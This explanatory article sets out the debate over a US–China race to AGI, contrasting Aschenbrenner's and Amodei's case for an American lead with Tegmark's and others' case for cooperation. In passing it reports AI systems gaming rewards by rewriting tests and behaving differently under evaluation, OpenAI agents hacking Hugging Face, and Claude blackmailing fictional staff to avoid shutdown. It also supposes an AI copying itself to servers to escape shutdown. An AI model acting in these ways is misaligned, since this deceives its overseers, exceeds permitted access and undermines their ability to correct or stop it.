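# The US–China race to AGI: the safety community's critique and the case for cooperation

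## The terms of the argument and where it came from

The US–China race to AGI is a contest, partly real and partly alleged, between the United States and China to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Observers disagree about whether China is racing at all. Since 2024 the contest has also divided people who worry that advanced AI could escape human control. Among them, the race-to-win camp holds that the United States or a group of democracies must reach AGI before China does, and should prioritize speed or a lead. The cooperation camp holds that racing endangers everyone, including the winner, and that Washington and Beijing should agree on limits.

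Both camps use the same half-dozen terms. They disagree mostly about the likelihood and order of the events those terms describe.

### The vocabulary

AGI has no settled definition. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) defined it as AI that can do "most intellectual tasks that human beings can, including AI development". In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) preferred the definition of DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, which requires human-level performance on essentially all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires only "most" tasks, but at the level of the most competent people. Under any of these definitions, a system would count as AGI if it could draft a contract, debug a payroll program and plan a chemistry experiment as well as people who do these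 things for a living, and could also do nearly all other desk work, but a program that could only play chess would not count, however well it played.

Whether AGI has already been achieved depends on how it is defined. Rendall and colleagues note that a few writers think it has. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 experts in 2023, the answers implied an even chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people in the field have since shortened their estimates to a decade or less.

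Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. For example, it might solve in an afternoon scientific problems that the world's specialists had worked on for decades. Rendall and colleagues compare the possible gap to that between people and frogs or fieldmice. US officials now use a similar phrase much more loosely. President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", or "SI", because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). An official statement about "SI" may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot, and a government dialogue with "super intelligence" in its title may not cover superintelligence.

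An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that results when AI systems do the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965, in a passage that Tegmark quotes, that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity will also beat them at designing machines. If a company's AI systems need six months to design their successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the second successor is ready after nine months and the third after ten and a half. The whole sequence fits inside a year, however many generations it has. A rival that starts the same sequence six months late is one generation behind at the six-month mark. By the middle of the twelfth month it is four behind, and its own first successor is still not ready.

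This arithmetic is why a lead of a few months can seem so valuable, but it depends entirely on the assumed halving. Rendall and colleagues describe how the feedback might run through software, better chips and faster chip production, and they think the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of it. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production, which may not speed up as much.

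Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. One ordinary way it can fail is through reinforcement learning, a standard training method in which developers reward a system for some measurable stand-in for what they want. Capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. For example, a developer who rewards a coding agent for passing tests may get an agent that rewrites the tests. Rewards also shape what a system does in training without showing developers much about why it does it, since many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and quite different behaviour elsewhere. Testing only partly solves this, because frontier systems (the most capable at a given time) can frequently tell when they are being tested, and sometimes act differently. Rendall and colleagues point to AI systems that have knowingly broken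 rules in pursuit of reward, and cite the investigations into how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026.

Nothing in the definition makes an aligned system benign to outsiders. An AI that faithfully serves an aggressive government is aligned with that government.

Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. For example, a system might copy itself to thousands of rented servers before its engineers switch off the original, leaving them unable to find all the copies. People who expect such behaviour argue that a system achieves almost none of its goals, whatever they are, once it is switched off, so a capable system has a reason to prevent this. The argument does not assume malice or consciousness. Tegmark compares the situation to that of the West African black rhino, which humans drove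 extinct because they had other plans for its habitat and horns, not because they hated rhinos. It remains unclear how likely any of this is. In a 2023 review of the evidence, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A state would have one if its AI could find and destroy every enemy missile submarine and mobile launcher, or build an impenetrable missile defence, because its rivals could then no longer deter it with nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear this outcome, but according to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. Others expect espionage to erase any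 lead before its holder could use it.

Together, these terms describe two different catastrophes. In one, Beijing gains a decisive strategic advantage from an intelligence explosion, with AI that is well aligned to the Chinese leadership. In the other, the explosion happens before anyone has solved alignment, and no government gains the advantage because none controls the AI. Few of the leading figures deny that either could happen. Tegmark says his opponents agree with him that smarter-than-human AI could take over, and differ only in predicting that they will keep control of it.

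### Three contests under one name

People say "the AI race" about at least three things.

The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta were each trying to be the first to build a model capable of AGI, on the theory that the first such model would keep improving itself and leave competitors behind. These companies, mostly based on the US West Coast, would be racing each other even without China.

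States also compete economically, over who gets the most growth, exports and industrial strength out of AI. This competition has no finish line, and a country that comes second in factory robots still benefits from the robots it has. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see "no single race, but multiple races", and that China concentrates on spreading AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of its economy.

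The two camps disagree about something narrower, a contest between states to reach AGI first. Its premise is that whoever gets there first takes everything, so the United States has to accelerate to win. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the same think tank, described this to the newspaper as the logic behind Washington's reluctance to hold formal talks on AI governance.

The three contests are easy to confuse because the same firms and chips serve all of them, and politicians rarely say which one they mean. Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted by Rendall and colleagues, could refer to any of them. But evidence about one contest often proves little about another. Impressive Chinese sales of humanoid robots are evidence about economic competition, but almost none about whether the Chinese state is trying to build AGI. A treaty that stopped both governments from seeking superintelligence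 could still leave them free to compete over robots, medicines and software. Tegmark proposes such an arrangement, with full-speed development of controllable "tool AI" and no AGI until someone can show how to control it.

### From a magazine essay to three summits

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the think tank that Tegmark heads, called on AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The loudest objection he heard was "But China!" In April he replied in *TIME* that the race to superintelligence was probably "a suicide race whose only winner is 'it'", a phrase that gave the cooperation camp its slogan.

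The opposing case took shape in 2024. In June Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays in which he called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible and argued that the free world must prevail. In October Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, endorsed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a lead in powerful AI and use it to bargain. Tegmark called the strategy a delusion in his reply, *The Hopium Wars*, published the same month.

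The idea had appeared in essays before it became an official recommendation in November 2024. That month the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Tegmark (2024) responded in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* that the project was itself a threat to US national security.

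The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*, which didn't specify the race. Rendall and colleagues (2026) quote the administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to victory.

Then the two presidents began to talk about AI. By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Anthropic's new model Mythos had alarmed both governments with its power as a cyberweapon, according to the Los Angeles Times. After the visit, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, as the South China Morning Post reported in *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

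In September Xi visited Washington, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks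 contains that agreement.

### What the two camps dispute

A reader can accept every definition above and still side with either camp. Tegmark now describes the AI safety community as split in two. The two sides disagree on five questions, some strategic and some factual.

If the winner of an AGI race would come out ahead and the loser would have to live under the winner, each government has a reason to race even if it would prefer that nobody did. That reason disappears for a government that believes both sides lose as soon as either one builds AGI. Most people's estimates fall between these extremes, so whether racing is rational depends on how likely loss of control is and how bad a rival's victory would be.

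Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to AGI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, doubts China's claims that it is uninterested and told the Los Angeles Times that its lag is not a deliberate strategy. If he is wrong, American haste may push China into the race.

Many who want the United States ahead say that a lead of months or years would let the leader slow down at the dangerous moment and do the alignment work properly. This is a prediction about how companies and officials would behave under pressure, and nobody has yet seen how they act when AGI is within reach.

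Whether an agreement with China could be kept depends partly on verification, meaning a way for each side to check that the other is complying. Arms control has usually relied on things that inspectors can count, such as planes and missiles. AI, as Rendall and colleagues observe, is harder to count, and assessments of what a given system can do are often wrong. Supporters of a treaty therefore need some other method of verification.

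For several years, researchers and former officials from both countries have met without authority to commit their states to anything, and it is unclear whether these meetings have influenced either government. Now that both presidents speak of dialogue and human control, supporters of the meetings can claim some of the credit. But a frightening new model and a thaw in trade relations might have led the governments to talk anyway.

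## The case for staying ahead of China

The best-known advocates of an American lead accept that a close race would make loss of control more likely, so they want the United States to be far ahead. They see no way to call off the race, and they fear what the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would do with superintelligence if China won.

### Aschenbrenner's route from dominance to a deal

Leopold Aschenbrenner set out the argument most fully in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI smarter than people. The legal-affairs site Lawfare reported that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis.

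Aschenbrenner starts with military power. In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and a US-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He then supposes that superintelligent AI, doing the work of billions of scientists and engineers, produces a century of military progress in less than a decade. Each year would then bring at least ten years' worth of new weapons, so a country two or three years ahead would have the coalition's advantage over Iraq. He thinks a lead of a few months might suffice if the intelligence explosion is fast enough.

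Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner believes the leader could disarm even a nuclear power, using better sensors to find its submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones to sabotage its launchers, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every missile it could fire. He has no historical case to support this claim, which is the one James Fearon disputes.

Aschenbrenner next argued that China could catch up, though many Americans in 2024 thought export controls had made that impossible. These are the US rules that limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. He wrote that Chinese factories could already make chips comparable to Nvidia's A100, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance. He thought China could afford this because making the chips is a small part of the cost of a data centre. Electricity might matter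 more. He expected the largest training cluster to need about 100 gigawatts, and over the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the whole United States has.

American companies had better algorithms, and Aschenbrenner guessed that these might soon help as much as having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he considered the companies' security so poor that Chinese spies could steal the algorithms or a finished model. If they stole a model that could do AI research, China could start its own intelligence explosion, so he wanted the labs locked down immediately. For planning purposes, he assumed China would make an all-out effort, which he expected to begin when the CCP "wakes up" to AGI.

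For people worried about loss of control, the most appealing part of the argument is that a lead gives developers time for safety work. Aschenbrenner expects that developers may need to pause for perhaps six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move much of their computing power to alignment research. A country two years ahead could pause for six months and still be eighteen months ahead, but a country two months ahead would fall four months behind, and he thinks it would almost certainly not pause. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead, and it works only if the leader chooses to use its lead for safety.

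Finally, once the United States is clearly going to win, it offers China a deal. China gets a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a guarantee that nobody will interfere in its affairs. In return, it accepts safety rules and a ban on the spread of the most dangerous technologies. Aschenbrenner's model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and backed the rules with its own military power.

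He thinks the deal has to come after the race because a country that cheated on an earlier one would gain too much. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a crash programme to build more would have changed little. But if a few months' lead in superintelligence is decisive, one secret project could overturn the agreement.

Under this plan, China will accept the offer only once it is sure it is losing, which is also when it has the most reason to attack American data centres. Aschenbrenner himself warns that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous", and hopes that a generous offer will prevent one.

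### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei reaches a similar strategy out of concern for democracy. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he predicts that AI will greatly improve health and reduce poverty, but he finds no strong reason to think it will favour democracy or peace. It may even help dictators by improving propaganda and surveillance. He concludes that democracies must be ahead when powerful AI arrives, so that they can set the terms of its introduction.

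Amodei's coalition, the entente, would secure its own chip supply, build larger AI systems quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy, until the holdouts were isolated and accepted the same terms. Amodei calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Tegmark writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the RAND Corporation also uses the word "entente", while other supporters of the strategy privately prefer "hegemony" or "crush China".

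Amodei asks more of Beijing than Aschenbrenner does. Aschenbrenner would leave the CCP alone within China, whereas Amodei would require adversaries to "give up competing with democracies". In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he adds that every member of the coalition should be required to reject AI-powered repression. A government that thinks it needs surveillance to survive might prefer to stay in the race and risk losing.

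In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's o1. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, and export controls seemed to many people to have failed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that the controls mattered more than ever. DeepSeek's underlying model performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older, and cost less to train. But he estimated that the cost of training a model of any given quality was already falling about fourfold each year, so somebody was bound to produce a cheaper one. He also didn't expect cheaper training to reduce the demand for chips, because companies usually spend the savings on training better models.

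Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips, worth about $1 billion. He thought a country could hide purchases of that size but would struggle to hide $10 billion worth. He therefore expected export controls to decide whether China had powerful AI at the same time as the United States. He worried even about parity, because he thought China could put more of its talent and capital into military uses.

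Amodei thinks chips are the bottleneck. Aschenbrenner praised export controls but thought China could probably make enough chips anyway, so he cared most about keeping American research secret. If he is right, chip controls may delay China very little unless the labs also become much more secure.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei still thought it impossible to stop AI development, because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them comply. But he said more about what a lead was for. If export controls slowed China for a few years, he argued, democracies could use the time to build AI more carefully and still win comfortably. He didn't think the delay could last longer than that, because China would eventually make its own chips. He also admitted that taking time over safety was in "genuine tension" with staying ahead. In September 2026 he went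 further and called for the industry to coordinate its pace.

### What Washington means by winning

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked for something much simpler, a Manhattan Project for AGI. This was the top recommendation of the 32 in its report of 19 November 2024, according to the government technology site MeriTalk.

The commission proposed two actions, neither of which concerns keeping the resulting AGI under control. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defense secretary would also give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in military procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

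Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. That is a reason to want to be first, but it doesn't show that China was close behind. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's view that the two countries were "neck and neck", but the commission was describing emerging technologies in general and added that the leader varied from one to the next. Its view is weak evidence of who was ahead on AGI, or whether Beijing was trying to build it.

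The commission was still promoting the idea in February 2025, when Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China and little interest in regulating AI.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a wider contest than the race to AGI. The administration declared that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI and compared it to the space race. It expected the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. It planned to speed up innovation, build data centres and power supplies, and export American AI to allies while tightening the enforcement of chip controls against adversaries. A country could win this race by selling the most chips, models and cloud services, even if nobody ever built AGI.

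In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei rejects the argument that selling chips to China helps America win by spreading its "tech stack" around the world. He compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the casings.

### Sprinting, holding a lead and withholding chips

People who say America must stay ahead may want it to sprint to AGI, to keep a lead and use the extra time for safety work, or to withhold chips from China without speeding up at home. Suppose American companies are on course to reach AGI in 24 months and Chinese companies in 30.

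A crash programme might let the United States reach AGI in 18 months instead of 24. Its lead would double from six months to twelve, but alignment researchers would have six months less to work. This is the commission's approach. It makes sense only if alignment is easy or researchers can solve it while development continues at full speed, because otherwise the United States will be the first country to lose control of its AI.

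People who want the US to stay ahead care more about the size of its lead than about when AGI arrives. With a twelve-month lead, American developers could pause for several months when their systems became dangerous, study them, and still finish first. This argument assumes that alignment is hard but that a few extra months or years would be enough to solve it. Aschenbrenner (2024) calls the control of AI much smarter than humans an unsolved but solvable problem, and warns that failure could easily be catastrophic. If the problem takes twenty years to solve, a two-year lead will be too short.

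Amodei makes a similar bet. He denies that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but he takes the risk seriously. In one experiment, Anthropic told its model Claude that it was about to be shut down, and Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. He still thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully.

Withholding chips is a way to delay Chinese AGI. If American companies were on track to reach AGI in month 24 and China in month 30, export controls that delayed China to month 42 would let American companies spend an extra year on safety, finish in month 36 and still be six months ahead. This strategy requires the least optimism about alignment, so someone who thinks alignment is very hard can support chip controls together with strict limits on American companies. But it depends on chips being the bottleneck, and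 on someone requiring American companies to spend the extra year on safety. Without that requirement, they could still finish in month 24 and have a longer lead.

Amodei proposes part of such a rule in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Independent testers would have to examine the largest models for dangers including loss of control, and the government could block the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk.

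These strategies are easy to merge because the original entente contained elements of each. Amodei wanted democracies to scale up quickly, gain at least a temporary advantage, and keep chips from their adversaries. A politician can quote him to support a crash programme, and a safety researcher can quote him to support export controls and a slower pace at home.

### Why a loss might be permanent

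Both men fear that a Chinese victory could last forever. If it meant only a few bad decades, trying to stay ahead would not be worth the danger.

Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. When Romania's army changed sides in December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power the same day. An army of robots that obeyed only him would not have changed sides. Aschenbrenner imagines millions of robot police, AI systems that assess every citizen for dissent, and near-perfect lie detection. A ruler with all this would not need to fear the coups and popular revolts that have removed many past dictators.

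Aschenbrenner says he supports democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants to live under a system that can discover and correct its mistakes. A regime that nobody can remove would keep its mistakes indefinitely. His case therefore doesn't rest on the superiority of American values. He also says he doesn't know the CCP's intentions and that it might behave responsibly abroad, but given the camps in Xinjiang, the suppression of Hong Kong and the threats against Taiwan, he is unwilling to take the chance.

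Amodei adds that China would not have to conquer anyone for this to happen. Even if several powers had equally good AI, each dictatorship among them could hold down its own population, which would have no powerful AI to resist with. So if the United States won the race and then guaranteed not to interfere in China's affairs, as in Aschenbrenner's deal, it could leave more than a billion people under the kind of permanent dictatorship he describes.

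Nobody knows how durable such a regime would be, since none has ever existed. But if tyranny could be permanent, it starts to look comparable to extinction, and someone who believes this may accept a real risk of losing control of AI in order to prevent it.

### The danger of a dictator at home

An American president with an obedient robot army would not need soldiers' consent either, and if the United States had a monopoly on superintelligence, no foreign power could restrain him. Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone with this power would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition. He "dearly" hopes that Americans can rely on the wisdom of the Framers of the US Constitution.

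A critic in Current Affairs finds this sort of trust naive. The critic accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while handing a terrible power to the US military under a president the critic considers dangerous.

Amodei takes the danger more seriously than this suggests. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors he fears, after the CCP, and his list also includes AI companies such as his own. Democracies have legal safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own citizens. But he notes that these safeguards are already eroding in some countries, and that governments might get around them because AI tools need so few operators. The US government, for example, could probably record every conversation held in a public place without violating the Constitution. Nobody could have listened to them all until now, but AI could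 transcribe them and work out who was disloyal.

His answer is to arm democracies within limits. He would forbid them mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and he doesn't want a handful of people to be able to run a drone army by themselves. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he suggests that autonomous weapons should be subject to court orders, perhaps with judges or a legal panel in control of an off switch, and that governments should never use them domestically. He would also stop agencies from buying citizens' data in bulk for surveillance, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's own.

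The comparison with China is fair in that Americans could impose such rules through courts, elections and a legislature, while Chinese citizens have nothing equivalent. But most of these rules are still proposals. Amodei himself complains that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act. A sprint would leave Congress even less time to pass the rules.

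## The case that an AGI race is a suicide race

Max Tegmark thinks the winner of the race probably won't control what it builds, whereas Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expect that it will. Most of Tegmark's case against their strategy follows from this view. He calls the contest a suicide race because the winner would not end up better off than the loser, as it would in an ordinary arms race. Both sides would lose massively as soon as either built AGI, so a two-year American lead would determine only which country the disaster started in.

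### Tegmark's premises

*The Hopium Wars* argues that AGI may arrive soon and will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it, and that an uncontrolled AGI will take power from the people who built it. It also argues that if the West races anyway, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety.

Tegmark cites forecasts from 2024 to show that AGI may be close. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had recently called it likely within five to fifteen years, and so had the researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Others, such as Andrew Ng, expected it to take much longer. But the date matters less to Tegmark than whether AGI arrives before alignment is solved. His argument would hold even if AGI took thirty years, as long as alignment took longer, and it would fail if alignment were solved first.

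Tegmark expects engineers to build AGI before they know how to make it safe. Engineers built aeroplanes before they could build a mechanical bird, and he thinks they are now building thinking machines without understanding how brains work. To make such machines safe, they would have to either control something much smarter than themselves or give it goals that suit humanity and that it will keep as it improves itself. Tegmark complains that most of what companies call alignment work only trains language models not to say harmful things. He compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. An interviewer would hear nothing objectionable but wouldn't know what the man would do with power.

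Tegmark challenged his readers to cite or publish an actual plan for controlling AGI. He added that any company claiming to have a secret plan was lying, because a company that might lose the race would want its rivals to have the plan too. This argument is weaker than he thinks, because someone with a plan could have another reason to keep it secret. One commenter under the essay had held back details of his own alignment plan because explaining how to align AI agents meant explaining how to build them, and he didn't want to speed up the race.

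But two years later, in September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for superintelligence and are not clearly on track to have one, as Smith (2026) reports in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. This is better evidence than Tegmark's opinion, since Hubinger works for one of the companies in the race and thinks it is trying its best. He also put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. That is alarming, but a risk of, say, 15% is a terrible gamble rather than certain suicide.

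In his statement on the proposed Manhattan Project, Tegmark gives two reasons why an AGI that nobody controls would take over. He expects an intelligence explosion to put it far ahead of its makers, and competition would push people to hand it more and more decisions, until it might be running the systems that keep the country secure. He says the world's leading experts agree that nobody could predict or control such a system.

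Experts are more divided than that. Rendall and colleagues report that 40% of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. The other 60% evidently put the chance below even, and an AI that seeks power may also fail to get it.

A few people expect humans to lose control and don't mind. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, for example, asks why the smartest shouldn't become powerful. Tegmark suspects this view would do badly in a global referendum.

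### Tool AI instead of AGI

As an alternative to racing to AGI, Tegmark proposes "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. He thinks it could provide almost everything people want from AI, including new medicines, self-driving cars and better schooling, and that governments should let companies build it at full speed. If focusing on tool AI means waiting another couple of decades for AGI, he thinks the wait is worth it.

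National safety standards would separate tools from AGI. An American company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and Tegmark wants similar rules for AI, with little or no regulation of harmless products and strict tests for dangerous ones. The tests would be quantitative. He says regulators currently require a jet engine to fail less than 0.0001% of the time per hour of flight, and a nuclear reactor to have less than a 0.0001% chance of a meltdown per year. An AGI developer would have to offer the same kind of guarantee before deploying its system, or before even developing it if the system might be uncontrollable. Tegmark thinks this would encourage companies to work on alignment, because whoever solved it could sell AGI at a great profit.

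He expects each government to adopt the standards for selfish reasons, without waiting for a treaty, since neither Washington nor the Chinese Communist Party wants one of its own companies to build something that overthrows it. Once both have adopted them, they will share an interest in making the rest of the world follow.

A commenter pointed out a gap in this argument, which is that a leader might accept some risk of uncontrolled AGI to prevent a rival's victory. The leader might also impose strict standards on consumer products while the army pursued AGI in secret. Self-interest would then lead to restraint only if each side could trust the other, or if everyone already agreed that AGI was uncontrollable.

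Events in 2026 seem to support the commenter. Xi Jinping warned in June of a "loss of control" of AI, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. But the Chinese government rejected American calls to slow down because it saw them as an attempt to preserve US dominance. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate. Leaders can evidently take the danger seriously, or at least say they do, without drawing Tegmark's conclusion.

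Tegmark's definition of tool AI was also disputed. It would include an AI agent that worked by itself for weeks, provided it was controllable, whereas most people think of a tool as something that does nothing until somebody uses it. One critic concluded that "tool AI" was just a new name for safe AI, but Tegmark had already said that companies would have to show that their products met the standards, which would be a change from present practice. That requirement makes general-purpose assistants hard to classify. Another commenter asked where OpenAI's o1, then a new model, would fit, since nobody seemed able to give a confident quantitative guarantee for it. If it fit nowhere, the standard would have banned an ordinary commercial product. Even a controllable assistant might help somebody write the code for an uncontrollable AI, and Tegmark accepted that reasonable standards would presumably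 forbid completely unrestricted assistants.

Enforcement would probably get harder every year. One commenter expected better algorithms and hardware to bring self-improving AGI within reach of small private data centres within ten years, and eventually of home computers. Governments would then have to take measures such as confiscating powerful personal computers, and he doubted they would go that far. Rendall and colleagues also think better algorithms are likely to put superintelligence within reach of widely available hardware in the long run. If so, Tegmark's standards could gain years or perhaps decades, but someone would still have to solve alignment in that time.

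### The Manhattan Trap

People who are optimistic about alignment have little reason to accept Tegmark's argument. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) tries to persuade them without settling how likely loss of control is. It grants the assumptions of people who want to race and argues that racing is still self-defeating.

They argue that a race to superintelligence makes sense only if two things are true. Superintelligence must give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, because otherwise the runner-up could accept second place. Governments must also know this and act rationally to protect themselves, because a government that didn't know would have no reason to race.

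The military assumption holds only if progress is sudden, since a rival could match gradual improvements or step in to stop them. It also requires superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrence.

Suppose all this is true, and Chinese military planners learn that an American project will succeed within a year. They expect China to lose its nuclear deterrent and any means of resisting the United States. A full-scale nuclear attack would be suicidal, but they might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles to try to destroy enough data centres and chip factories to erase the American lead, gambling that Washington would not respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman mention a war game about AI races in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is only weak evidence, since players risk nothing when they start a war.

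Katzke and Futerman think the three ways the United States might avoid such an attack would all fail. First, China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. Second, the United States might keep its progress secret, but China could monitor its electricity use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers. Third, China might have less reason to attack if it thought it could still win. But it would think this only if the race were very close, and then the US lead would be too small for the six-month pause for safety work that Aschenbrenner wants.

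Better security doesn't solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal American research, the United States loses its lead. If they can't, an attack may be China's only way left to stop the project.

The same assumptions make loss of control more dangerous. If an AI can defeat the armed forces of a superpower, it can also defeat those of the country that built it. They also make loss of control more likely. To gain a decisive advantage, the AI must surpass every other advanced AI as well as every army, which probably requires extremely fast improvement. Safety methods that worked in March might fail on a system many times more capable in June, and researchers would have almost no time to invent new ones. Aschenbrenner's argument for racing relies on this kind of intelligence explosion.

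Even an obedient superintelligence could destroy American democracy. It would give the officials or executives who controlled it as large an advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as it gave the United States over China. A well-designed system might refuse illegal orders, but Katzke and Futerman argue that designing one is partly a constitutional problem, and that a secret crash programme would leave neither the time nor the public scrutiny to solve it.

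A shorter version of the argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), describes the dangers as successive barriers. The country has to avoid an attack, then control the AI, then keep its democracy. If it had a 70% chance of overcoming each barrier, it would have about a one-in-three chance of overcoming all three. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each side would prefer restraint if it believed the other would also hold back, which game theorists call a trust dilemma.

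The trap argument applies better to Aschenbrenner than to others in the race-to-win camp, because he openly expects a decisive advantage. Amodei sometimes does, as when he hopes for an "eternal 1991", but he also fears a China that merely equals the United States, or that uses AI to make its dictatorship permanent at home. Someone with those fears may want to stay ahead even if superintelligence never gives anyone military dominance. The Trump administration's contest for markets and standards doesn't depend on such dominance either. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

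Even if China fully understood the danger of a US AGI project, it might still decide that bombing the project would be worse, because that would mean attacking a nuclear power.

### War before anyone wins

States have fought preventive wars before when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, writing in the field of international relations, see several reasons to doubt that governments would attack over AI. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States risking nuclear war over rows of computers that appear to be doing harmless work.

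They don't think these reasons are conclusive. In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy put the chance of escalation at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. So the danger of an attack may be small for years and then rise sharply, just when developers most need time to work on safety. Some strategists hope to turn the threat of sabotage into a stable deterrent.

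The politicians' disbelief also has a downside. A leader who thinks superintelligence is fantasy won't start a war to stop it, but probably won't spend much on controlling it either.

A war over Taiwan is a more familiar danger. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States could already fight over its status. An AI race would make Taiwan more valuable to both countries and a crisis there more likely to end in war.

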